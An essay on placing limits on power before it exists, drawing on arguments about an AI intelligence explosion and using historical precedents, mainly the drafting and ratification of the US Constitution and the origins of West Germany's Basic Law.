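# Setting Limits on Power Before It Arrives: Precedents from Constitutions, Atomic Energy and Outer Space, and Their Use for AI

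## Why the timing of checks on power might matter

Constitutions, treaties and statutes limit what powerful people and states may do. Most of these limits deal with a power that already exists, such as a king or a standing army. A smaller number are set earlier, when people expect a new power but nobody holds it yet. The delegates who wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 limited the presidency before anyone held the office. In 1967 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that barred its parties from claiming the Moon, two years before anyone landed there.

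Some writers on artificial intelligence want similar early limits for AI, and argue that the parties whose agreement matters will accept them only for a short while, before it becomes clear who will hold the power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets out this claim at length. William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher, both work at the research group Forethought. They think that AI systems able to replace human researchers could bring about an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research, and that a century of technological change might then fit into a decade. This would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. One danger they list is that whoever controls such a system takes over a country, or more than a country.

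MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the control of power should not be left for superintelligence to solve, partly because a group with AI of middling ability could seize a country before superintelligence exists. The later, more capable system would then belong to that group, and nobody else could use it to restore the balance. Many people who expect superintelligence think that only one problem needs solving beforehand, which is alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. On their view, if alignment fails, nothing else will matter, and if it succeeds, people can hand every remaining problem to the superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. For example, there is limited point in searching for drug candidates by hand today if AI will soon do it far better.

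They also argue that some remedies are available only in advance, for three separate reasons: rules set now tend to persist, institutions take years to build, and rivals strike bargains more readily before they know which of them will win.

### Checks, windows and entrenchment

A check is a rule or body that can stop or punish a person or institution in power against their will. For example, a court is a check on a president if it can void the president's orders and the army and civil service follow its rulings. An advisory board that the president may ignore doesn't count, because it can't stop or punish the president.

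A window is the period in which the parties that must consent to a check would accept it. Historians can dispute when a window opened and when it closed. Each check has its own window, since a government may be willing to sign a ban in a year when it would refuse inspectors. Many windows fall within a founding moment, a short period in which people write the basic rules of a state or an international regime.

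Agreement alone does not make a check on power last. It also needs what lawyers call entrenchment. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) defines entrenchment, in its most general sense, as making political change harder than it otherwise would be. Formal entrenchment does this through the text of the law. Article V of the United States Constitution, for instance, requires large majorities both to propose and to ratify an amendment. The extreme form is the eternity clause, a constitutional provision that no amendment may lawfully alter, such as Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law.

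A rule can also be hard to remove when no such text protects it. Congress could repeal Social Security, the American public pension programme, by an ordinary vote. The programme survives because it created and mobilised its own defenders, and Levinson and Sachs point out that President Franklin Roosevelt designed it to do so. They call this functional entrenchment.

Their distinction concerns how a rule becomes hard to change. The historical cases require a slightly different one, between a rule that is hard to change and a rule with effective entrenchment, meaning that it continues to restrain what the powerful do. A constitutional article may stand for seventy years without amendment while governments steadily do what it seems to forbid. An ordinary statute, though easier to amend, may restrain every government that inherits it. James Madison, one of the chief designers of the American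 Constitution, called the worst case a parchment barrier, a limit that exists only on paper, with nobody able and willing to enforce it.

### Precedents and time lags

The argument from precedent is that early rules outlast the circumstances in which people wrote them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give two examples. Governments are now settling norms and laws on autonomous weapons, which could affect how large a drone army each country later builds. In space law, they expected major new agreements by around 2027 and noted that the last significant one had stood effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years.

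MacAskill had already made a broader form of the argument in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), comparing history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools and sets. The Crooked Timber blog post *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) lists this pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" among the book's contentious claims.

There are reasons to doubt that early rules tend to last. People remember the rules that survived, and a list of long-lived treaties leaves out every early rule that lapsed within a decade. A rule may also last because nobody has wanted to do what it forbids, in which case its age is weak evidence of its strength. If early rules do last, weak ones last too, and a government that signs one may use it for decades as a reason to refuse anything stronger.

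One argument for setting limits early is that institutions change slowly. Treaties take years to negotiate and new institutions take years to staff. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily speed this up much, because people would still do the negotiating, voting and learning. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration had to announce its advisory meetings at least fifteen days ahead, and its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine came almost a month after the trial results, despite efforts to hurry. They put most weight on the lag in changing who is in charge. Political terms and the tenures of most chief executives last years, and finding a replacement can take months or longer, so whoever is in charge when a period of rapid AI progress begins may still be in charge when it ends.

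If an inspectorate takes five years to agree, fund and staff, and the danger arrives in four, then starting today is already too late, even if every government wants the inspectorate. Unlike the argument about bargaining, this one doesn't depend on anyone being selfish or having something to hide.

Constitutions are meant to endure, but Horowitz observes in *Constitution-Making* that they are often products of the particular crisis that forced their creation. If governments agree to serious checks only under the pressure of a crisis, the time-lag argument shows that they should start early but gives no reason to think they will. The opportunity to set limits may come late, in which case the problem is when it begins rather than when it ends.

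MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an "if-then" agreement might help with this. Governments could sign limits on taking resources in space that would come into force only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had reached one per cent of the size of the Earth's. They would give up little by signing, but would have to keep the agreement once it required them to give up a great deal.

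### Bargaining before anyone knows the winner

The last of the three arguments uses the philosopher John Rawls's phrase "veil of ignorance", which describes a state in which those who write the rules do not know which position they will hold under them. Rawls used it for a thought experiment about justice. MacAskill and Moorhouse use it more literally, to mean that nobody yet knows who will hold the most power after the intelligence explosion.

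They imagine the United States and China agreeing that whichever country reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each side could rationally sign, they argue, because a country values a guarantee of 20% of the world's power and resources more than a 20% chance of controlling all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share. They apply the same reasoning within a country. Almost everyone in the United States today might agree that no single person or tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain from AI, those people will work harder to protect their expected gains, and the agreement will no longer be nearly unanimous.

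A small model shows how much depends on the odds. Two rivals, A and B, compete for a prize. A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Each values a share s of the prize at the square root of s, so half the prize is worth about 71% as much to them as all of it, and the first tenth matters far more than the last. The square root is an illustration, chosen because it keeps the arithmetic neat. It does not come from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who make their case in words.

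Without a deal, A's expected value is p. A sure share s is worth √s to A, so A prefers the deal whenever s is larger than p². Likewise B, whose chance is 1 − p, wants a share larger than (1 − p)², so B will accept any deal that gives A less than 1 − (1 − p)². The possible deals lie between these two limits, a range of width 2p(1 − p).

| Chance that A wins | Smallest share A accepts | Largest share B leaves to A | Width of the range |
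|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.9999 | about 0.02 |

As A pulls ahead, the range of acceptable deals narrows and shifts in A's favour. At even odds, B might get anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of the prize. When A has a 99% chance of winning, B can get at most about 2%. The width of the range is also the largest share of the prize that the two can spend on enforcing the deal, for instance through inspectors or guarantees, while both still prefer the deal to the race. At even odds, they could spend up to half the prize this way. At 99 to 1, spending even 3% would rule out every possible agreement.

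In this model, the window for a deal narrows slowly while the race is close and quickly towards the end, and it closes only when the outcome is certain. A rival with an 80% chance of winning still has good reason to deal. As MacAskill and Moorhouse remark elsewhere in the paper, 80% of a very large pie is much better for a leader than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing.

The result depends on several assumptions, the first of which concerns the rivals' attitude to risk. If both are indifferent to risk, so that half the prize is worth exactly half the whole, A demands at least p, B will leave A at most p, and the range vanishes whatever the odds. If they are risk-seeking, and second place feels to them much like last place, each demands more than its expected share and no split satisfies both. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the wealth on offer to be so great that decision-makers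 who understood it would care more about avoiding disaster than about getting a slightly larger share. That seems reasonable for someone who wants comfort and security, but it is less convincing for a leader who wants to remake the world according to a doctrine, to whom each further part of the world may matter as much as the last.

The rivals must also roughly agree on the odds. Suppose instead that each privately puts its own chance of winning at 80%. With square-root values, each then demands at least 64% of the prize, and the demands add up to 128%. Agreement becomes impossible once both sides rate their own chances above about 71%. So the rivals must recognize that the outcome is uncertain, and two confident rivals may refuse a deal when an outsider would give them equal chances.

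### Holding the winner to the deal

The model's larger assumption is that somebody can hold the winner to the bargain. Before the race ends, A signs because it prefers a sure half to an even chance of everything. Once A has won, it can keep everything by breaking the agreement, so its reason for signing is gone. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such commitments credible is "very challenging", and add that AI itself might help. Part of any answer is verification, which lets one party find out whether another is keeping the agreement. But even if B learns of a breach within the hour, it may have no way to respond.

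Constitutional lawyers face the same difficulty inside a single state. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asked why a president with majority support would obey a constitutional limit in a war or an economic collapse, when both the president and the majority believe the crisis demands the opposite. He traced the doubt to Thomas Hobbes, who reasoned that a sovereign able to repeal the laws can free himself from any of them, and so is not bound by them. The usual reply is that courts enforce the limits. Levinson objected that this only moves the question back a step, because it leaves unexplained why people with armies obey judges.

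In Levinson's reading, Madison's answer was to stop relying on written prohibitions and give the power of decision to people whose interests would lead them to support the limits. Levinson finds that this works only if those people keep the right interests and the arrangement that gives them power itself resists change. He says Madison neglected to explain how either condition would be met. The argument about the veil therefore explains why parties agree to a check on power, but not why the check survives. Its survival most plausibly depends on who is still strong enough to object once the winner is known.

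Early agreement also has drawbacks. People who write rules for a power that does not yet exist know less about it than those who come later, and the distance that makes them fair also makes them prone to guard against the wrong thing. Horowitz notes that a wish to avoid repeating unpleasant experiences usually heavily influences drafters of constitutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that decision-makers in 1925 could not have precisely anticipated the century that followed, and they recommend measures that would do good across many possible futures.

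Entrenchment also serves people who already have power. Levinson and Sachs describe how Wisconsin's Republican legislature in 2011 sharply cut the ability of public-sector unions, which mostly support Democrats, to take part in politics, while exempting the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Courts and scholars are generally suspicious of one majority's attempts to bind the next, but they make a major exception for constitutions. That exception is easier to justify when the drafters did not know whom the rules would favour, so the veil matters for this reason as well as for making agreement easier.

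### Ackerman's constitutional moments

The idea that basic rules are open to change only occasionally is older than the debate about AI. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman describes a normal politics in which elected representatives bargain and pass ordinary laws while most citizens attend to their own lives. On rare occasions, a mobilised public settles questions of fundamental principle, and the results override ordinary laws. Ackerman calls this constitutional politics. According to *New Deals*, a New Republic review of the first volume of his *We the People*, he finds three such "constitutional moments" in American history: the founding, the years after the Civil War, and the New Deal of the 1930s.

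Ackerman's account of why these periods end differs from the argument about the veil. In *The Future of Liberal Revolution*, from an October 1991 lecture, Ackerman called liberal revolutions "passing events" and urged statesmen to use them to lay new foundations before the opportunity is lost. They end when citizens return to their private concerns, either because they are tired or because the revolution has succeeded. A window could therefore close while the future balance of power was still entirely uncertain. Ackerman also expects the opportunity to return, as old principles harden and a later generation mobilises to replace them. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that once the window closes, there may be no later generation in a position to try.

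Suzanna Sherry, reviewing the same volume, objected that Ackerman gives inadequate criteria for telling which past moments have special constitutional importance. The reviewer for The New Republic thought he drew too sharp a line between the two kinds of politics, and saw a continuum with many lesser reform efforts along it. Anyone looking for past windows risks the same mistakes, because it is easy to find a window wherever a famous document appeared and to overlook the quiet years in which people also changed the rules. According to the review, Ackerman also claims that each of his three moments broke the legal rules then in force for changing the constitution. If he is right, formal entrenchment gave way each time enough people opposed it.

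### Five cases

The three arguments lead to different expectations about the past. If precedent matters, early rules should have outlived the situations that produced them. If time lags matter, some parties who were willing to agree should have run out of time. If the veil matters, parties should have signed while it was unclear who would win and refused once it was clear, and any check that a clear winner freely accepted after winning counts against the argument. Five cases from before the age of AI can test these expectations. In each, people expected a particular power to arrive.

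- The United States Constitution of 1787 and the Bill of Rights of 1791: a national government able to tax and to raise armies, with a single president at its head.
- The West German Basic Law of 1949: a new German state, which might fall to an anti-democratic movement as the previous republic had fallen to Hitler, and which a few years later acquired an army.
- The Japanese constitution, in force from 1947: a Japan that would govern itself again after the American-led occupation, and in which the generals might return to power.
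- The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which failed: atomic weapons, which the United States alone possessed and which its officials expected the Soviet Union to build in time.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967: the ability of the United States or the Soviet Union to station nuclear weapons in orbit and to occupy the Moon.

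## The United States Constitution, 1786 to 1791

In the American case, one document both created the power and limited it. Before 1787 the thirteen states shared little more than a Congress, which worked under a wartime agreement called the Articles of Confederation. Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone, and any change to the Articles needed the consent of every state legislature. *Introduction to Ratification in Virginia* (2023), from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, describes how this rule blocked a federal tax. In February 1781 Congress asked for a five per cent duty on imports to pay its war debt. By the autumn of 1782 every state except Rhode Island had agreed. Rhode Island refused in November, and in December Virginia withdrew its own consent. Congress tried again in 1783, but that attempt failed in 1787 because New York would agree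 only on terms that Congress could not accept.

Trade was another grievance, and in January 1786 Virginia's legislature invited the other states to a meeting on commercial regulation. It took place at Annapolis, Maryland, from 11 to 14 September. Delegates from only five states came, and they called for a larger convention in Philadelphia the following May to consider the system of government as a whole. Meanwhile farmers in Massachusetts had taken up arms against taxes and debt collection in Shays's Rebellion. The violence lasted until February 1787 and frightened property owners far beyond Massachusetts. George Washington complained of "combustibles in every State". On 21 February 1787 Congress also called for the convention.

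Fear of too little government created this opportunity to set limits on power. People who wanted a stronger union needed the consent of others who distrusted one, and checks on it were part of what they offered in return.

The convention reached a quorum on 25 May 1787 and finished on 17 September. On 21 June 1788 New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify, which was enough to bring the Constitution into force. The new government began work in the spring of 1789, with Washington as president. The first ten amendments, the Bill of Rights, took effect on 15 December 1791.

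### The checks in the text

The new powers were large. Congress could tax, borrow, regulate trade and raise armies, and a single president would command those armies (National Archives, *The Constitution of the United States*).

To become law, a bill had to pass both the House of Representatives and the Senate and then go to the president. If he objected, he had ten days, not counting Sundays, to return it with his reasons, and it then became law only if two thirds of each house voted for it. Voters chose the whole House every two years, while state legislatures chose senators for six-year terms, a third of them every two years. (Voters have elected senators directly since 1913.) A faction that swept one election would still face a Senate in which most members had kept their seats.

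Congress could fund the army for no more than two years at a time, so a newly elected House could stop funding an army it feared. The president could make treaties only if two thirds of the senators present agreed. Federal judges served during good behaviour, and Congress could not cut their pay.

Impeachment dealt with a president who abused the office. The House brings the accusation and the Senate tries it, with the Chief Justice presiding. Conviction requires the votes of two thirds of the senators present. The Senate can remove an official and bar him from future office but can impose no other penalty, though he may still be prosecuted in the ordinary courts.

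Article V sets out how to amend the Constitution. Two thirds of both houses of Congress may propose an amendment, or two thirds of the state legislatures may require Congress to call a convention to propose one. Three fourths of the states must then ratify it. The convention route owes its final form to George Mason of Virginia, who objected just before the Constitutional Convention ended that Congress could otherwise block amendments, according to the Heritage Foundation's account of the drafting. With thirteen states, ten had to ratify, so any four could block a change. This made amendment easier than under the Articles of Confederation, which let a single state block a change, though people now cite Article V as a model of strict entrenchment.

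Article VII let the Constitution take effect among the ratifying states once conventions in nine of them had approved it. This broke the Articles of Confederation, which required all thirteen legislatures to agree to any change. *From Parchment to Power*, an essay in Crisis Magazine, explains that the delegates did this because Rhode Island had not even sent anyone to Philadelphia, and because state legislators had an obvious motive to reject a text that moved many of their powers to Congress. The episode strongly supports Ackerman's claim that founders break the existing rules of change. The unanimity rule was about as strong a formal barrier to change as a text can provide, and it lasted a little over seven years.

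The nine-state rule in Article VII also weakened the bargaining position of a state that held out. Such a state could dictate terms under unanimity, but now it lost leverage with every state that joined.

### Bargaining in secret

The delegates met behind closed doors and agreed to publish nothing. They recorded votes by state, not by name, and Mason argued that a written record of a man's opinions would make it harder for him to change his mind. They kept the secret well. *Farrand on the Federal Convention of 1787* dates the end of secrecy to the publication of the official Journal in 1819. Thomas Jefferson, then in Paris, called the rule an abominable precedent. Madison, who had been a delegate, said in old age that no constitution would have come out of public debates. Nobody can test his claim, because no parallel convention met in public.

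The delegates fought hardest over representation. On 29 May the Virginia delegation proposed a legislature in which representation in both houses would depend on population or tax contributions. The small states, which had an equal vote in the old Congress, backed a rival plan from New Jersey that only amended the Articles. The convention rejected that plan on 19 June, but the small states still would not give up their equal vote. On 16 July, by five states to four with Massachusetts divided, the convention agreed to base representation in the House on population and give each state an equal vote in the Senate.

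Every delegate knew how big his state was, so there was no veil of ignorance over this dispute, and most argued accordingly. The small states got equal representation in the Senate because they could credibly threaten not to join.

In August 1786, seven northern states in the old Congress outvoted five southern ones to let the foreign secretary, John Jay, give up navigation of the Mississippi for 25 or 30 years in return for a trade treaty with Spain. Southern delegates still had that vote in mind when they arrived in Philadelphia the next year. According to the Center's introduction, they saw the two-thirds rule for treaties as a way to give a united South a veto. The rule guarded against a specific loss that they had nearly suffered.

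The veil of ignorance did apply to one matter, the election of the House. On 31 May Mason argued that ordinary voters should choose its members. He told the delegates that however rich they were, within a few years their descendants would be scattered through the lowest classes of society, so family feeling as well as humanity ought to make them protect the poor. The argument is close to Rawls's, except that the delegates were uncertain about their grandchildren's position rather than their own. It was sincere, and the convention did give the election of the House to the voters. But no delegate expected his heirs to be slaves, so the argument gave enslaved people no protection.

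The delegates also thought they knew who would be the first president. Pierce Butler of South Carolina wrote in May 1788 that the president's powers were greater than he had wished. He said they would have been smaller if many members had not "cast their eyes towards General Washington as President" and decided what powers to grant based on their opinion of his virtue. If Butler was right, trust in Washington loosened the limits on every later president. The delegates could not know who nearly all of those presidents would be, but they do not seem to have kept this in mind throughout.

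### Ratification and the promise of amendments

Five states ratified by early January 1788, three of them unanimously. Then the supporters, who called themselves Federalists, ran into serious opposition from the Antifederalists, many of whom objected that the Constitution lacked a bill of rights. On 12 September 1787, Mason had supported a motion to draft one, saying it would take a few hours with the state declarations to copy from, but the state delegations voted it down unanimously. He was one of three delegates present on the last day of the convention who refused to sign.

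The turning point came in Massachusetts, where most of the elected delegates at first opposed the plan, as the historian Lance Banning notes in Liberty Fund's *Amendments recommended by the Several State Conventions*. Governor John Hancock had stayed away from the convention with gout, which often struck him when it was politically convenient. The Center's *John Hancock’s Speech in the Massachusetts Convention* (2025) describes a deal that a Federalist committee offered him. He would present as his own a list of amendments the committee had secretly written, and the Federalists would back him for re-election as governor and then for vice president, or for president if Virginia's refusal to ratify made Washington ineligible. Friends carried him into the hall on a litter on 30 January, and the next day he proposed that Massachusetts ratify outright and recommend nine amendments for adoption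 afterwards. The convention agreed on 6 February, by 187 votes to 168. Six of the seven remaining states copied this procedure.

In the last days of debate in Virginia, according to Concordia University Irvine, George Wythe moved to ratify the Constitution and send amendments to the first Congress, while Patrick Henry wanted the other states to consider amendments before Virginia ratified. Henry's side lost by 88 votes to 80 on 25 June, the date given in the Center's *Virginia Chronology, 1776–1791* (2023), and Virginia then ratified by 89 to 79.

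Ratification was harder still in New York, where Antifederalists outnumbered Federalists by more than two to one. The Center's *New York Ratifies the Constitution, 26 July 1788* (2024) describes how the Federalists delayed and arranged for express riders to bring news from other conventions. Word of New Hampshire's vote arrived on 24 June and of Virginia's on 2 July. Rejecting the Constitution now meant staying outside a union that already existed, so the Antifederalists sought to ratify with conditions instead. One plan would have let New York leave if Congress called no convention within four years. On 23 July an Antifederalist, Samuel Jones, moved to replace the words "upon condition" with "in full confidence", and won by 31 to 29. Alexander Hamilton, a leading Federalist, then read a letter in which Madison said that Congress would not treat a conditional ratification as valid. Three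 days later New York ratified, by 30 votes to 27.

Teaching American History's *Introduction to the Virginia Ratifying Convention* estimates how the delegates stood when they arrived at three of the close conventions. The last column below is calculated from the final votes.

| State | Date in 1788 | Final vote | Estimated split on arrival (for–against) | Changes of mind that would have reversed the majority |
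|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 6 February | 187–168 | slight majority against | 10 |
| New Hampshire | 21 June | 57–46 | 52–52 | 6 |
| Virginia | 25 June | 89–79 | 84–84 | 6 |
| New York | 26 July | 30–27 | 19–46 | 2 |

The promise of amendments won these votes because it let doubtful delegates vote yes without abandoning their objections. The Federalists gave up little by making it, since a recommendation was not binding and they could have ignored it once they had won.

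### Keeping the promise

In 1789 the Federalists had large majorities in the first Congress, and many members thought amendments could wait. The Antifederalists' one serious remaining threat was a new convention, which two thirds of the state legislatures could demand under Article V and which could reopen the whole Constitution. New York's delegates had unanimously approved a circular letter urging the other states to seek one. In the autumn of 1788 Virginia's lower house rejected a milder Federalist resolution by 85 to 39, as the Center records, and approved Henry's call for a second convention.

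Madison had other reasons to act. Henry's allies in the legislature had kept him out of the Senate, and he had won his House seat after promising voters that he would support amendments. North Carolina and Rhode Island were still outside the union. On 8 June 1789 he put nineteen proposals to the House. The introduction to *Madison's Resolution for Amendments to the Constitution* attributes them to his wish to prevent a second convention. The House passed seventeen amendments and the Senate reduced them to twelve, which Congress sent to the states on 25 September. North Carolina joined the union that November. Rhode Island joined in May 1790, after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

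The Federalists kept the promise in a form that suited them. Madison told Edmund Randolph, in a letter that opens the National Archives' *The First Congress*, that the amendments left the "structure & stamina" of the government almost untouched. Of the nine items on the list that Hancock had presented, the grand jury, the civil jury and the reservation of undelegated powers to the states reached the Bill of Rights, the last without the word "expressly", which would have given it force. Congress also sent the states an article on the size of the House, which they did not ratify. It did not send them the proposals to restrict federal taxes, federal control of elections, chartered monopolies and the reach of the federal courts, so any Antifederalist who had traded his vote for limits on the taxing power did not get them.

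The states ratified ten of the twelve articles. Vermont's admission in 1791 had raised the number of states to fourteen, so ratification required eleven, and Virginia became the eleventh in December. Massachusetts, where the bargain began, did not ratify the Bill of Rights until March 1939, according to the Center's *State Legislative Actions Regarding Congress Proposed Amendments to the Constitution*.

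### Beard and the question of motive

In *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution of the United States* (1913), the historian Charles Beard argued that the delegates knew what they owned, rather than standing behind any veil, and wrote a constitution to protect it. He found in Treasury ledgers that forty of the 55 delegates had held public securities, the government's war debt, whose price would rise once a national government could tax to repay it. He argued that holders of money, securities, manufactures and shipping wanted the Constitution, while small farmers and debtors did not. He also estimated that no more than about a sixth of adult men had voted for ratification.

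Beard's thesis dominated American textbooks for a generation, until two books in the 1950s badly damaged it. Robert Brown (1956), in *Charles Beard and the Constitution*, pointed out that many of the ledger entries dated from after the convention, so they showed who owned debt in the 1790s rather than in 1787. Forrest McDonald (1958), in *We the People*, traced the property of the Philadelphia delegates and of well over a thousand members of the state conventions. He found farmers and security holders on both sides, in proportions that varied by state, and no single economic division between supporters and opponents.

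Counts of this kind cannot separate the effects of a man's different interests. He might be a merchant, a creditor and a slaveholder at once, and those interests could favor different votes. In the 1980s the economists Robert McGuire and Robert Ohsfeldt used regression to estimate the effect of each characteristic of a delegate, and of the people he represented, on the probability of his vote, with the others held constant. Merchants and owners of securities were more likely to support the Constitution, and debtors and slaveholders less likely. The full results, in McGuire's *To Form a More Perfect Union* (2003), support part of Beard's thesis, since property did influence votes, but they show separate tendencies rather than a contest between two classes. The evidence for Philadelphia is weaker than the statistics suggest, because the convention recorded no individual votes and researchers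 had to infer them from speeches and notes.

In *The Political Structure of Constitution Making*, Calvin Jillson and Cecil Eubanks (1984) found that principle best explained how delegates divided on the general design of the government, while interest best explained how they divided on clauses with visible winners, such as those about trade or slavery. That is roughly what the veil would predict, and it fits the record of debates better than Beard's account does. It also means that the veil applied to some clauses more than others, depending on how easily delegates could work out who would gain.

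The margins at ratification were so thin that even a modest effect of delegates' property on their votes could have decided the outcome. So could John Hancock's ambition, or the speed of the rider who carried news of New Hampshire's ratification.

### Madison's doubts about written limits

Madison published his two most relevant essays on consecutive days in February 1788. They appeared in *The Federalist*, a series he wrote with Hamilton and Jay to persuade New York to ratify the Constitution. In *Federalist No. 48*, Madison argued that precise written boundaries between the branches, which he called "parchment barriers", were not enough. Most of the state constitutions had relied on them, he wrote, and the legislatures had overstepped them. In Pennsylvania, an official council had reviewed the government's conduct in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had broken the state's constitution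 in many important cases.

Jefferson had proposed that two of the three branches, each by a two-thirds vote, could call a convention of the people to correct a breach of the constitution. In *Federalist, no. 49*, Madison agreed that the people should be able to decide on "great and extraordinary occasions", but he opposed appealing to them often. He argued that two branches that had combined against the third would never call a convention. Each appeal would also imply that the government was defective, which would weaken the respect that governments gain with age and partly depend on. Frequent appeals would stir up public passions. Finally, legislators had the most friends and relations among the voters, so they would win most of the seats at a convention and be judges in their own case.

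In his third objection, Madison explained why agreement had been possible. He wrote that the existing constitutions were made when danger suppressed quarrels, people trusted their patriotic leaders and were angry at the old British government, and "no spirit of party" had attached itself to the changes. He did not expect those conditions to return. Unlike the veil theory, his explanation was that people agreed because they were frightened and united, not because they were uncertain about who would gain. Both causes may have been at work in 1787, though the close votes of 1788 suggest that there was less unity than he implied.

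Madison applied the same scepticism to bills of rights. He wrote to Jefferson in October 1788 that overbearing majorities had repeatedly violated them in every state. Jefferson replied that a declaration of rights would put a legal check into the hands of judges, and Madison used that argument in his speech of June 1789. In 1798, despite the First Amendment, a Federalist Congress made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the government, Congress or the president, and Federalist judges sent opposition editors to prison. In this instance elections, rather than the amendment or the judges, protected free speech. Voters voted the Federalists out, and the law lapsed in 1801.

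### Parties and the separation of powers

Madison's alternative to written limits was to rely on the interests of officeholders, which assumed that a senator would think of himself first as a senator. National parties formed within a few years, and Madison helped organise one of them. Senators then had a strong reason to side with a president of their own party.

The rules for electing the president were the first to fail. Under the original text, each elector voted for two people without saying which he wanted as president, and the runner-up became vice president. The drafters had expected electors to choose among eminent individuals. In 1800 the Republican electors all voted for their party's two candidates, Jefferson and Aaron Burr, who tied at 73 votes each. The House needed 36 ballots to choose Jefferson, and the Twelfth Amendment changed the procedure in 1804.

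The other checks received no such repair. Levinson and Richard Pildes (2006), in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, argued that competition between the branches depends largely on whether different parties control them. When one party holds the presidency and both houses, the people who hold the checks have little wish to use them. Impeachment is weakened most, because conviction requires a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which nearly always needs votes from the president's own party. Between 1868 and 2021 the House impeached presidents four times, and the Senate convicted none of them. In the 2021 trial, seven senators from the president's party voted to convict, the most ever, but the total of 57 votes was still ten short. The threat of impeachment may still restrain presidents despite these acquittals, and Richard Nixon resigned in 1974 when he learned that he would lose. But impeachment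 has become harder to use as the parties have grown more disciplined.

### Slavery and the Senate

The convention also entrenched things it should not have. Several clauses protected slavery without using the word. Three fifths of the enslaved population counted towards a state's seats in the House, and so towards its votes for president. A person "held to Service or Labour" who escaped to another state had to be returned. Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808, a concession to South Carolina and Georgia, whose delegates said their states would otherwise stay out of the Union. Madison objected that twenty years would bring all the harm anyone could fear from the trade. Article V put the import clause beyond amendment until the same date, as a temporary version of an eternity clause.

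Congress passed a ban on importing enslaved people that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. By then the trade had done the harm Madison predicted. South Carolina reopened its port in 1803, and by the usual estimate traders landed about 40,000 captive Africans there before the ban.

The other exception in Article V has no end date. No state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. In the 1790 census, Virginia had about thirteen times as many people as Delaware. In 2020 California had nearly seventy times as many as Wyoming, but each still had two senators. The small states asked for this protection in the last days of the convention and got it in exchange for their signatures, and no state has lost its equal vote since. Whether that counts as a success depends on what one thinks a check is for, since the rule restrains a national majority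 just as firmly when the majority is right.

The convention's bargain over slavery did not hold. Many delegates had expected population to move south and west, so that southerners would in time control the House as well as half the Senate. But immigrants mostly went north. By 1860 the enslaved population had grown from about 700,000 to nearly four million, and the free states had a secure majority in the House. They still had no lawful way to abolish slavery in the states that kept it, because an amendment needed ratification by 25 of the 33 states and 15 states permitted slavery. Fifteen states could block an amendment even in a union of fifty.

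In March 1861, after seven states had seceded, Congress tried to save the union by strengthening the Constitution's protection of slavery. It sent the states an amendment that would have barred any future amendment letting Congress abolish or interfere with slavery where it existed. Only a few states ratified it, and the Civil War began the next month. Slavery ended through the Thirteenth Amendment in December 1865, after a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Eight of the 27 states whose ratifications made it law had belonged to the Confederacy.

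## The West German Basic Law, 1948 to 1949, and the army of 1956

Unlike the Philadelphia delegates, who limited a kind of national government they had never lived under, the Germans who wrote a constitution in 1948 and 1949 had watched an earlier one fail. That constitution, adopted at Weimar in 1919, gave the Weimar Republic a president elected by voters for seven years, who could dismiss the chancellor, dissolve parliament and, under Article 48, govern by emergency decree. From 1930 the parties could not agree on how to respond to the Depression, and chancellors without a majority relied on President Paul von Hindenburg's decrees. In the election of July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists won more than half the seats between them, enough to bring down any government, though they would never have formed one together.

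Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor in January 1933. A month later, after a fire at the parliament building, Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended basic rights. On 23 March, with the Communist members under arrest or in hiding and stormtroopers in the hall, parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws, including laws that departed from the constitution. The law needed a two-thirds majority, as a constitutional amendment did, and only the Social Democrats voted against it. The Nazis never repealed the Weimar constitution, which remained formally in force throughout their twelve-year dictatorship and is a clear example of a parchment barrier.

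### Drafting under occupation

By 1948 the United States, Britain and France had fallen out with the Soviet Union and wanted to build a West German state from their occupation zones. On 1 July their military governors gave the heads of the eleven state governments three papers, which Germans call the Frankfurt Documents. The text reprinted in German History in Documents and Images' *Authorization for Convocation of a Constituent Assembly in the Trizone* (1948) covers the constitution's content in a single sentence. The constitution had to be democratic and federal, protect the states, provide "adequate authority" and guarantee individual rights. The governors planned to keep other powers under a separate occupation statute, including control of disarmament, approval of every constitutional amendment and the right to resume full power in an emergency.

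The state leaders feared that a constitution for the western zones would make the division of Germany permanent. Meeting at Koblenz from 8 to 10 July, they asked for a provisional "basic law" written by a "parliamentary council", and got both names. They also avoided the referendum that the governors had prescribed, and the state parliaments ratified the text instead.

About 35 delegates then met on the island of Herrenchiemsee in Bavaria from 10 to 23 August. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, they produced a report of several hundred pages containing a complete draft constitution with a commentary. Carl Friedrich, an adviser to the American military government, was pleased with the result from the standpoint of American policy.

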